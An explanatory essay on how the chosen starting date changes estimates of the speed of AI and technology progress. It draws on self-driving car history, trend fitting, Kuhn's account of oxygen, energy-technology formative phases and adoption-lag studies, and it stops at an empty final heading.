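# How the choice of starting point changes estimates of the speed of AI progress

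## What a rate of progress is measured from

An estimate of how fast a technology develops can be a duration, such as the decades between a first prototype and a commercial service, or a rate, such as a test score that doubles every seven months. Both require choosing a starting point, the date or event from which to measure, and most technologies have several defensible ones. Historians and economists have long argued about how to date inventions, and the same difficulty now affects claims about how fast artificial intelligence is progressing.

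*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) points out that growth forecasts already shape government policy and private choices about education and careers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) warns that if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, capabilities may outpace safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond. Ord mentions one possible restriction, a limit on how much capability may rise per month. Enforcing such a limit would require agreement on what to measure and which earlier level to compare it with.

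### Self-driving cars from five starting points

On 8 October 2020, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that members of its public service in Phoenix, Arizona, could now ride in cars with no human driver (Waymo 2020). How long this took to achieve depends on when one starts counting.

*Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2021), a history by one of the field's pioneers, credits a Japanese engineer, Tsugawa, with the first attempt to guide a road vehicle using a camera and onboard signal processing. The car followed guide rails for a short distance at about 10 km/h, and Tsugawa's group published the work in 1979. Dickmanns's group in Munich fitted a five-ton van with cameras and microprocessors. In the spring and summer of 1987, the van drove itself at its top speed of 96 km/h on a stretch of autobahn not yet open to the public.

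An American account might well begin on 13 March 2004, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the California desert. Fifteen vehicles started on a 142-mile course, and the best covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). The account could also begin in 2009, when Waymo's company timeline says Google started the self-driving project that later became Waymo. A third possible starting point is 20 October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in a small prototype with nobody driving. Waymo (2023) describes Mahan as the first person to ride in a fully autonomous vehicle.

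The table shows the number of years from each of these events to the Phoenix opening and to October 2026, when Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026), *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

| Starting point | Years to the Phoenix opening (October 2020) | Years to service in 15 cities (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsugawa's camera-guided car (published 1979) | 41 | 47 |
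| Van at 96 km/h on an empty autobahn (1987) | 33 | 39 |
| First DARPA race (March 2004) | 16.6 | 22.6 |
| Google's project begins (2009) | 11 | 17 |
| First ride with no driver on public roads (October 2015) | 5 | 11 |

People who think AI needs decades to get from the laboratory to the street can start from the guide rails, while those who think it needs a few years can start from Mahan's ride, and neither group has its facts wrong. Most of these dates, though, come from parties with a stake in them: Dickmanns built the van, DARPA ran the race and Waymo built the prototype. It is also possible to start earlier than 1979, since a radio-controlled car drove up Broadway in 1925, although a person in the car behind was steering it.

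The durations differ less, in proportion, as the end point moves later. The longest duration in the table is about eight times the shortest when measured to 2020, and about four times when measured to 2026. The choice of starting point therefore makes the largest proportional difference for recent technologies.

### End points and measures

Calculating the speed of AI progress requires a starting point, an end point and a measure of what changed between them. The end point and the measure can be as hard to define as the starting point.

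Earlier in 2020, before the Phoenix opening, between 5 and 10 percent of Waymo's rides already had no driver, but the passengers were a select group who had signed confidentiality agreements. On opening day, only existing members could use the service, and other people joined over the following weeks. A stricter analyst might require heavy use and choose 2025, when Waymo gave 15 million rides, or a future year.

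Top speed seems a natural measure for a car, but it does not capture how well a self-driving car copes with ordinary streets. Tsugawa's car managed 10 km/h and the Munich van 96 km/h, but the prototype that carried Mahan in 2015 had a top speed of 25 miles an hour, about 40 km/h. Measured by top speed, the technology went backwards for 28 years, even though it had become better at handling ordinary streets.

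### Zero, first observation and lower threshold

A starting point can be the date from which a duration is counted ("33 years since the autobahn run"), the first observation in a fitted trend ("the trend since 2019") or the lower threshold of an interval ("from human level to superintelligence"). Writers often switch between these meanings, but they shouldn't, because changing the date affects each one differently.

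If a period starts at s and ends at T, its duration is T − s, so moving the starting point back ten years adds exactly ten years.

A fitted trend behaves otherwise. Suppose the best AI system scored 10 on some test in 2016, 14 in 2018, 22 in 2020 and 26 in 2022. The usual method, least squares, draws the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible, and its slope is

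b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the date of each observation, yᵢ its score, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. Here the slope is 56/20, or 2.8 points a year. Now replace calendar years with "years since 2015", and then with "years since 1985". Every tᵢ shifts by the same amount and so does t̄, so the differences in the formula stay as they were and the slope remains 2.8. Only the intercept moves, from 6.8 to −77.2, and the intercept is just the line's height at a date for which there are no data. The duration up to 2022 has meanwhile gone from 7 years to 37.

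Adding an earlier observation can change the estimated rate of progress. If somebody finds that a system scored 8 in 2006 and includes that score, the slope falls from 2.8 to about 1.0. Relabelling the time axis doesn't change the slope, although people might describe both changes as "starting the trend earlier".

A common calculation divides a score by the years since invention. For the 2022 score of 26, this gives an average speed of 3.7 points a year with a 2015 invention date, but 0.7 with a 1985 date. The calculation assumes a score of zero in the year of invention, which adds a data point that nobody observed. Changing the invention date moves that point and so changes the average, though it would not change the slope of a straight line fitted only to the observed scores. The slope does change if the analyst fits the trend against the logarithm of years since the start, because moving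 the start date then stretches some gaps between observations more than others.

A lower threshold is a chosen level of performance, and the starting date is when AI reaches it. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the research group AI Impacts took a human beginner's level to be 800 on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their results. The first complete chess program, in 1957, seems to have already played at about that level. Programs passed the best human rating some 49 years later, in 2006, and kept improving. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a 1999 book that gives no source for it, and because another chart puts a machine above beginner level around 1950, which would make the interval 56 years.

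ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that programs must sort into categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that image recognition took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then 3 more to reach that of a trained one. Measured from beginner level, it reached the top of the human range about sixteen times as fast as chess did, but measured from the first attempt, it was less than three times as fast. Forecasts of AI takeoff, the passage from a stated early level of AI capability to a much higher one, depend on the choice of starting level in the same way.

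### Exponential growth, logarithmic scales and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of change is proportional to its size. Ord writes this as dA/dt = kA, where A is the quantity, t is time and k is a constant. The solution is A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the value at time zero. Moving time zero changes A₀ but not k, so the doubling time, ln 2/k (roughly 0.69/k), is the same wherever on the curve one begins.

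*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI capabilities double every seven months. This means they grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year, which the paper gives as an annual growth rate of over 200 percent. It extrapolates this curve to 2030 and estimates that AI will then be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or 200 times as capable as its successor, GPT-5. Both multiples come from the same curve, so the 25-fold difference between them is due entirely to the choice of baseline model.

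Small differences in doubling time add up. A capability ten doublings away, roughly a thousandfold increase, would arrive in 70 months if each doubling takes seven months and in 50 months if each takes five.

A doubling time can also be easy to compute but mean very little. The best vehicle in DARPA's first race, in 2004, travelled 7.5 miles. In the second, 18 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. That increase is about 4.1 doublings, or one every four months or so. If the best vehicle of 2004 had reached 15 miles, the doubling time would be nearly six months. Two observations on different courses cannot support either figure, and the length of the second course capped the distance vehicles could cover.

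On a chart with a linear scale, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. The position of this bend depends on how far the chart extends, and a few more doublings move it to the right, so it can't show when progress began. A logarithmic scale removes the bend by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes as much room as the step from 100 to 200. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The scale also makes the effect of a threshold easy to read. For steady exponential growth, the time from a lower level L to a higher level H is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H/L), so halving L adds exactly one doubling time to the interval.

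Exponential growth rarely lasts. In an S-curve, growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches a limit. Ord gives the standard equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which K is the ceiling. When A is a tenth of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still nine-tenths of what it was at the start, so it is hard to distinguish an S-curve from an exponential using early data. Growth can also be faster than exponential for a while. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, describes self-improving AI as a possible cause, but says limiting conditions should bend such growth into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite.

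Estimates of AI progress can differ widely even when they use the same organisation's measurements. METR, which tests AI models, had found that the length of task leading models complete half the time, called their time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. By their measure, the S-curve's error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

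That comparison is weaker than it looks, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because the two curves minimise different things. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the S-curve minimises errors in the time horizon itself. On a logarithmic scale, predicting twice the true value is an equally large mistake at one minute and at 100 minutes. On the ordinary scale, the squared error is 1 at one minute and 10,000 at 100 minutes, so the earliest models barely affect the fit. The choice of scale can therefore have much the same effect as dropping the first years of data. The models in the fit also stop at November 2025, and adding a year of newer ones could move the S-curve's steepest point a long way. Ge and colleagues say that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they offer theirs as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile.

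### Random error and bias in dates

Most starting dates are uncertain by a few years. If the errors fall randomly in both directions, they partly cancel out in an average. With a typical error of five years per technology, the mean duration for 25 technologies is off by about one year. In a single recent case, the error doesn't cancel out. Five years is 15 percent of the time from the autobahn run to the Phoenix service, and all of the time from Mahan's ride to that service.

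Bias arises when the start rule, the criterion for choosing the starting point (such as first prototype or first sale), differs systematically between the things being compared, and it does not cancel out. Cancer screening is a well-studied example from medicine. *Assessing lead time bias due to mammography screening* (Syriopoulou, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) defines lead time as the time from a tumour's detection through screening to the point at which symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. A patient who dies of cancer at 70 survives for three years after diagnosis if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, but for six years if screening finds the tumour at 64. With screening, the patient counts as a five-year survivor despite living no longer. Studying more patients would not remove this bias, because early detection moves the starting point in the same direction for all of them.

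Comparisons between technologies can mislead when their starting points differ. If a researcher dates older machines from their first working prototypes and AI products from their public launches, the AI products will seem to have spread faster even if both went from prototype to widespread use at the same pace. Adding more machines dated the same way will make the false result look more secure without correcting it.

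*Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* describes two ways medical researchers can keep the date of diagnosis from affecting their results. They can compare death rates in screened and unscreened populations or, in randomised trials, measure from the day each patient was randomly assigned to a group. The nearest equivalent for technologies is to apply one start rule to every case, which requires deciding whether the idea, the prototype or the first sale counts as the beginning.

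## Why an invention has no single date

Many historians of science and technology have concluded that an invention does not happen at a single moment, and that better records would not reveal one. This makes it hard to choose between the idea, the prototype and the first sale as the invention's date.

### Who discovered oxygen, and when

The best-known argument for this view comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he asks who discovered oxygen and when.

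At least three people have a claim to the discovery of oxygen. Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley, a British clergyman, collected it in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury and thought it was nitrous oxide. In 1775, he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. That same year, Antoine Lavoisier, in France, reported that the gas was unusually pure ordinary air. By 1777, he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

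Kuhn finds a problem with every date for the discovery of oxygen. If discovering oxygen means holding a sample of it, Priestley's claim is weak, because his sample was impure and everyone who ever bottled air has held impure oxygen. If it means knowing what the gas is, even 1777 is doubtful, because Lavoisier believed for the rest of his life that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" that became a gas only by uniting with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, but oxygen had become a standard chemical substance before they dropped either idea. Kuhn argues that discovering a new kind of thing takes time because it involves recognising both that the thing exists and what it is.

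The tests chemists used also affected the date. To judge the quality of air, they mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured the gas that remained. Ordinary air left about one volume. Oxygen left nearly the same amount, so both Priestley and Lavoisier took it for a kind of air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. If the standard recipe had been different, chemists might have recognised oxygen sooner.

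Kuhn thinks the choice of date is arbitrary only within limits. He says that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774, and that somebody had by 1777 or shortly afterwards. X-rays emerged in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December 1895. A range of three years or seven weeks makes little difference to a duration of a century. Kuhn also allows that a discovery can happen in an instant if scientists already have all the concepts they need, but then what they find is not a new sort of thing.

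Kuhn's lower limit of 1774 for the discovery of oxygen depends on leaving out Scheele, whose unpublished work, he says, had no effect on the events that interest him. This is a sensible way for a historian of influence to choose a starting point, but a historian who counted unpublished work would need an earlier limit.

### Several inventors, several dates

Even when each inventor's work has a clear date, an invention may have several inventors. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) explains that Ogburn used such cases to argue against "great man" theories of history. Ogburn wrote that if Newton and Leibniz had never lived, some other mathematician would have discovered calculus. On this view, an invention becomes more or less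 inevitable once the necessary knowledge and the need for it exist. The important date is then when both conditions were first met, and patents don't record that date.

The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) points out that the discoveries can be years apart. A scientist may publish a finding that nobody notices, and it enters science only when someone else rediscovers it, so the first publication is a poor guide to when the finding began to matter. The theory of multiples is itself an example. Merton found that people had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half, and he traced some of its ingredients to Francis Bacon, about 350 years before his own paper.

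In 1961, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If so, discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

This claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of famous multiples show only that multiples are possible. Merton acknowledged that historians ordinarily don't know how many people worked on a problem without solving it. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes Clancy's estimate that the rate of reinvention is around 8 percent per decade, but also a study of patent disputes between 1998 and 2014 that suggests about 0.02 percent per year, roughly a fortieth as much. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed more than 40 million journal articles and counted papers as multiples if they independently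 displaced the same earlier work in later citations. Their results support Merton's view that discoveries arise from historical context. But the distribution of multiples had a long tail, which doesn't fit the Poisson distribution that Merton's model assumed.

Both these estimates and an invention's date depend on what counts as the same invention. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 inventions and needed three definitions of "multiple". The first covers separate descriptions of the same basic idea. For example, Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built the device, and the materials of the time almost certainly made a working one impossible. If a description is enough to count as an invention, the transistor dates from 1926, 22 years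 before the Bell Labs patent effort.

S. Colum Gilfillan, a colleague of Ogburn, calculated in 1935 that an average of 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent. Another 50 years passed before the invention came into important use. The whole process is more than four times as long when measured from the idea instead of the machine.

### Invention, innovation and use

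The economist Joseph Schumpeter separated invention, the creation of something new, from innovation, its introduction into commercial practice, and from diffusion, its spread among users and competitors. Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, describe this more or less linear sequence as the usual picture of technological change. Schumpeter considered an invention economically irrelevant until somebody put it into practice. So economists who follow him have a good reason to start with the first commercial use, and they would not count Lilienfeld's patent as the starting point.

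The historian David Edgerton, in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), argues for paying attention to a still later period, when people used a technology most. He objects that histories organised around inventions focus on when technologies were new. Steam power, for example, is associated with the early industrial revolution, but it was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both in absolute terms and relative to other sources of power.

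Dating a technology by its use is a good way to find out when it mattered, but it requires choosing a threshold, because use grows gradually and can fall and rise again. It also leaves out the years of preparation, which a forecaster with a new prototype most wants to know about.

### What a start rule settles

A simple reply to Kuhn's argument is that a date can be well defined once somebody states a start rule. If the rule for oxygen is the first recognition of a distinct gas that makes up part of the atmosphere, then Lavoisier discovered it by 1777. Economists who try to date the beginning of industrial growth, as W. W. Rostow did with his "take-off", can give the same reply.

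A rule makes dates comparable, but the right date depends on the question. A study of how long a demonstration takes to become a product should start from the first prototype. The first sale is a better starting point for studying how quickly customers buy a product once it is available.

Applying a rule also takes judgement. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, dated the first commercial application of various technologies in two ways, from published lists of innovations and from their own research. The two dates are usually within two years of each other, but for steam locomotives the lists give 1824 and their own research gives 1814. For bicycles, the lists give 1839 and their own research gives 1861.

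The date given for an invention can even fall after the technology first existed. Bento and Wilson date the invention of the mobile phone to 1973, from a US patent, but its first embodiment to 1946, 27 years earlier, when there was a mobile phone in a car.

### Sixteen energy technologies

Bento and Wilson measured how long energy technologies take to get ready for mass adoption. They call this early period of trials, first buyers and competing designs the formative phase. Their 16 technologies range from stationary steam engines to compact fluorescent lamps, and include products that use energy, such as cars and mobile phones. They studied each one in its initial market, such as Denmark for wind power and China for e-bikes, so their durations exclude adoption lags in other countries.

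They considered three indicators for the start:

- **First embodiment:** the first significant prototype or demonstration.
- **First commercial application:** the first use outside the laboratory, or the beginning of production.
- **First sequential commercialisation:** the first commercial application that led to a series of products and was not just a one-off.

There were five kinds of indicator for the end. Two measure supply: when the technology reaches 10 percent of its eventual total, in units or installed capacity, and when the size of a single unit reaches 10 percent of its eventual maximum. Analysts can identify these dates only afterwards, once they know or can estimate the final level. The other three concern the market: when the number of manufacturers peaks or then falls by more than 30 percent, when costs fall by the largest percentage in a year, and when 2.5 percent of potential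 adopters have the technology. The last threshold comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who called the first 2.5 percent of adopters "innovators".

To compare technologies, Bento and Wilson needed one indicator for the start of the formative phase and one for its end. They looked for indicators that matched the processes described in earlier research, had data for most technologies and agreed with the other indicators. They chose the first sequential commercialisation as the start and adoption by 2.5 percent of the potential market as the end. By these indicators, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, to 85 for stationary steam engines. When they instead counted from the earliest start indicator to the latest end indicator, the average was 75 years.

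The preferred start date had a correlation of 0.93 with the average of the other two start dates. This agreement is a weaker test than it sounds. Start dates span more than 250 years across technologies, so indicators can disagree by decades and still be highly correlated. For wind power, for example, the three start dates are 1887, 1891 and 1977.

The table gives both estimates for seven of the technologies and shows how much of the difference comes from each end.

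| Technology | Preferred dates | Widest dates | Preferred duration (years) | Widest duration (years) | Added by earlier start | Added by later end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 1717–1802 | 1712–1880 | 85 | 168 | 5 | 78 |
| Cars | 1888–1911 | 1873–1955 | 23 | 82 | 15 | 44 |
| Coal power | 1908–1917 | 1878–1957 | 9 | 79 | 30 | 40 |
| E-bikes | 1970–2005 | 1891–2005 | 35 | 114 | 79 | 0 |
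| Wind power | 1977–1992 | 1887–2002 | 15 | 115 | 90 | 10 |
| Mobile phones | 1979–1993 | 1946–2001 | 14 | 55 | 33 | 8 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 1980–2000 | 1973–2000 | 20 | 27 | 7 | 0 |

The starting point explains only part of the gap between 22 and 75 years, because the wider estimate also moves the end. The two effects can be separated for 14 of the 16 technologies, where Bento and Wilson's dates reproduce both of their durations. Across these 14, the widest estimates add 802 years in total, of which 372, or 46 percent, come from the earlier start. Wind power and e-bikes contribute 169 of the 372. For the other 12 technologies, the earlier start accounts for about a third of the increase.

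The choice of start date still matters a lot. The average for these 14 technologies is 23 years with the preferred dates. Moving only the start to its earliest date raises the average to about 50 years, moving only the end raises it to about 54, and moving both raises it to about 80.

The choice of starting point can also change which technology looks faster. With the preferred dates, wind power took 15 years and cars took 23. If both are measured from their first embodiment to the same end dates, wind power took 105 years and cars took 38. The disagreement over wind power's starting point is partly about whether the turbines of the 1890s and the three-bladed Danish machines of 1977 are the same technology.

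### What the preferred start leaves out

Bento and Wilson acknowledge that starting with sequential commercialisation omits earlier development and experiments. Under the same rule, the history of self-driving cars would begin with the first continuing sale of driverless rides and would leave out Tsugawa's car, the Munich van and the DARPA races.

This omission complicates one of Bento and Wilson's explanations. They connect the short formative phases of jet aircraft (7 years) and nuclear power (13 years) with the urgent demand and generous funding around the Second World War. But their preferred starting points are the Comet airliner in 1952 and the Soviet power station at Obninsk in 1954, both after the wartime work had finished. That work may well have shortened the phases that followed, but they are also short because the war years aren't counted.

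They also found that technologies develop faster when they can readily replace an existing one. Five such technologies, including wind power, averaged 17 years, while six that needed new infrastructure or habits averaged 31. Bento and Wilson call the result only indicative, because the sample is small and they assigned the categories subjectively. The result also depends on the starting point, since moving wind power's start to 1887 would by itself raise the faster group's average to 35 years. Using first embodiment for every technology would lengthen the slower group's times too, but by much less in the known cases: 5 years for steam engines, 15 for cars and 30 for coal power.

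Some of the preferred dates may reflect the available records. For six technologies (bicycles, coal power, gas power, motorcycles, wind power and mobile phones), Bento and Wilson's preferred start is the first year of their data series. They put the start of coal power in 1908, although they also list an Edison power station as its first commercial application in 1882. Starting in 1882 would make coal power's formative phase 35 years long instead of 9.

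### From the last patent to the launch

Research on consumer products shows how much can depend on the wording of a start rule. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) studies incubation time, the years between the completion of a product's development and its first substantial sales. It measures this period from the last patent filed before the launch to the year when substantial sales data begin. For 32 household products sold in the United States, incubation time averaged 8.3 years, with a median of 7.

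The dishwasher had the longest incubation, 23 years, from its invention in 1889 to its launch in 1912. Kohli and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the need for special soap and for changes in how families divided housework. The trash compactor took only one year, from a patent in 1970 to its launch in 1971. Even that figure depends on which patent date is used, because the official patent gazette that Kohli and colleagues cite for the compactor dates from 1972, and counting from publication would put the invention after the launch.

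Kohli and colleagues chose the last patent to keep their estimates conservative. This choice matters for the zipper, which was first patented in 1893 and patented in its modern form in 1913. Sales took off only in the 1930s, about 20 years after the modern patent but about 40 years after the first.

Agarwal and Bayus (2002) studied 30 product innovations in the United States and found an average of about 30 years between invention and commercialisation, followed by another 14 before sales took off. The two studies don't cover all the same products, so the rule for choosing a start date may not explain the whole difference from Kohli and colleagues' 8.3 years. But a reader who saw only the two averages might think they measured the same thing.

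Specialists can also confuse the rules for dating an invention. In *Time to get ready*, Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018) note that different researchers start from a recognised date of invention, the start of development or the first commercialisation. They cite Kohli and colleagues as an example of starting when development begins, but Kohli and colleagues start when it ends.

The years before launch contain useful information. Products with longer incubation times generally took longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. Adding incubation time to a sales forecast that already used the product category, launch year and early sales cut its average error from 33 to 26 percent. A forecaster who starts at the launch because sales data start there loses some of this information.

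### Whether early phases have become shorter

Bento and Wilson found no clear sign that formative phases have become shorter for more recent technologies. In their sample, formative phases averaged 28 years for the eight technologies with the earliest invention dates and 16 years for the eight later ones. Most of that difference comes from one eighteenth-century technology, the stationary steam engine. Without it, the earlier group's average falls to 20 years.

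Other research is mixed. Bento and Wilson cite two studies from 2010 that found that the diffusion of consumer products had not sped up. But they also cite Golder and Tellis (1997), who found that products introduced after the Second World War took less time to reach a sales take-off, and Meade and Islam (2006), who discuss studies suggesting that diffusion sped up over the past century.

Some of these studies may disagree because they cover different stages. In Kohli and colleagues' data, incubation time, the wait between the last patent and the launch, had almost no correlation with the year of launch (0.02). The time from launch to peak sales tended to be shorter for products launched later (a correlation of −0.61). Whether the same products show acceleration therefore depends on where the measurement starts and stops.

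However, part of that acceleration may come from missing cases. Video recorders, CD players, personal computers and mobile phones, all launched between 1975 and 1983, had not reached peak sales when the data ended, so their time to peak is unknown. The recent products with a known time to peak are therefore disproportionately those that peaked quickly.

Bento and Wilson's sample has a similar gap, because it includes only technologies that had already reached the mass market. They say that carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and buries it, had arguably not begun its formative phase by 2016. Because it was outside the sample, the years engineers had already spent on it could not raise the average for recent technologies.

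## How the chosen first year changes comparisons of adoption speed

People often say that each new technology spreads faster than the last. The usual evidence is a chart of how long various technologies took to get from invention to widespread use, so each bar depends on the date given for the invention.

### Television from 1926, the internet from 1991

In 2014, the news site Vox published a chart of the years between a technology's invention and its use by 25 percent of the US population. Newer technologies appeared to reach that level sooner. A day later, Matt Novak objected to the starting dates in Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up*. Vox counted radio from 1897, apparently because of one of Marconi's experiments, and television from 1926, when John Logie Baird first demonstrated it in public. Neither was on sale at that point. But Vox counted mobile phones from 1983 and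 the internet from 1991, around the time ordinary people could get them.

Novak tried dating each technology from an early demonstration. This moved the starting point for mobile phones to the mid-1970s and for the internet to 1969, when a computer at UCLA sent the first message to one at Stanford.

The choice of first year has a large effect on the comparison between television and the internet. Eight percent of American households had a television in 1950 and 59 percent had one in 1954, so television passed 25 percent between 24 and 28 years after Baird's demonstration. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses figures that put American internet use at about 20 percent in 1997 and 60 percent in 2002, so the internet passed 25 percent around 1998. That is 7 years after Vox's starting point but 29 years after Novak's. If both technologies are timed from a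 demonstration, the internet was no faster than television to reach 25 percent.

Novak called the corrected chart nearly as worthless as the original, because "invention" is a messy concept. Vox later replaced its data with figures from the Federal Communications Commission. Dating each technology from its first sale would have been just as consistent as Novak's rule, and would have shortened the adoption times for radio and television instead of lengthening the internet's.

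### Working out when a technology arrived

Economists have tested the same claim across many countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They infer the arrival date from the shape of the country's diffusion curve. Later studies write the curve in this simplified form:

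y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. β₁ sets the height of the curve and β₂ sets its long-run trend. The last term makes growth fast just after the technology arrives and slower later, because in Comin and Hobijn's model each new production method adds less the more methods a country already has.

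If β₃ is 1, the last term adds about 20 percent a year to growth five years after a technology arrives, but only 5 percent a year after twenty years. Economists can therefore estimate the arrival date from how quickly growth slows. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) shows this with telephone lines. The curves for different countries have much the same shape, but a curve is further to the right if telephones arrived later and lower if the country used them less intensively.

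The equation contains the invention year, τ, and the adoption lag, D, only as the sum τ + D, which is the arrival date. Economists can therefore estimate the arrival date from data on use, but not τ or D separately. They take the invention year from historical sources and subtract it from the arrival date to get the lag, so an earlier invention year lengthens every country's lag by the same amount.

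The choice of invention date does not change the gap between two countries in adopting the same technology. If a technology reached one country in 1890 and another in 1920, the second was 30 years behind, regardless of when the technology was invented. Disputes about invention dates can still affect comparisons between technologies.

Estimates of the average adoption lag have been fairly stable as the data have changed. Comin and Hobijn estimated 47 years in a 2008 draft covering 15 technologies in 166 countries, and 45 years in the published version (2010). Comin and Mestieri estimated 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Comin and Hobijn also found that lags had shortened throughout the past two centuries, so adoption began accelerating long before digital technology.

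### The invention years in WIPO's data

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this research to electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network. It estimated lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, with technologies ranging from 119 years for ships to 2 years for 4G. Lags fell by about 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. At that rate, a technology invented a century after another takes about a third as long to reach the average country.

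Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) conclude in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a post about the results, that each generation of technology diffuses "exponentially faster" than the one before.

Their invention years follow different rules. Electric cars start in 1973, with a General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars around 1900. Solar power starts in 1954, with a silicon cell at Bell Labs. Wind power starts in 1978, with a large Danish turbine, whereas Bento and Wilson's earliest date for it was 1887. 2G, 3G and 4G start with commercial launches in Finland (1991), Japan (2001) and Norway (2009).

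WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) has some better-matched dates in a separate chart of prototypes and market introductions for energy technologies. The arrival dates don't depend on the invention year, so anyone can recalculate the average lags by subtraction.

| Technology | Starting point in the estimates | Average lag (years) | Another starting point | Average lag from there (years) |
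|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell | 56 | 1983, market introduction | 27 |
| Wind power | 1978, large turbine | 23 | 1957, prototype | 44 |
| Electric cars | 1973, prototype | 37 | 2008, market introduction of lithium-ion car batteries | 2 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 1983, Vox's date | 4 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1969, first message | 20 |

In the original estimates, solar power took 33 years longer than wind power to reach the average country. Those estimates count solar power from a laboratory cell, but wind power from what WIPO's other chart treats as its market introduction. The gap shrinks to 12 years if both are counted from a prototype, and to 4 years if both are counted from market introduction. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, scalability and government support may explain such differences, but there is much less difference to explain when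 the starting points match.

The estimated lag for electric cars changes even more with the starting year. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of a WIPO report, presents them as an exception to the trend towards shorter lags, and attributes this to their need for charging networks and the late arrival of policy incentives. Those obstacles were real, but if the lag is measured from market introduction, as it is for 4G, electric cars and 4G both have an average lag of 2 years. The match is approximate because the 2008 starting date is for a battery and the data on electric cars cover 26 countries from 2010 onwards.

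With Novak's starting point, the internet's average adoption lag rises from 6 to 20 years, longer than the 14 years for both PCs and mobile phones. With Vox's date of 1991, the lag would be minus 2 years, meaning that the average country adopted the internet two years before it was invented.

The first year also depends on what counts as a new technology. Comin and Hobijn distinguish a new version of the tractor from the first tractor. 4G looks more like a new version, since it was an upgrade for companies that already had masts, licences and customers. Giving each mobile generation its own starting point almost guarantees a short lag, and a new model of tractor would probably have had a short lag too if dated the same way.

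WIPO's report also plots generative AI beside the estimated lags, at close to zero. It measures this lag from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to a few days later, when people in virtually every country had used it. The lag comes from a different method than the others because, according to the opening chapter, generative AI doesn't yet have the long-run data needed for the statistical analysis. AI companies had built generative models before ChatGPT, and the rule used for electric cars would measure from one of those instead of from a public launch.

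### Adoption before invention

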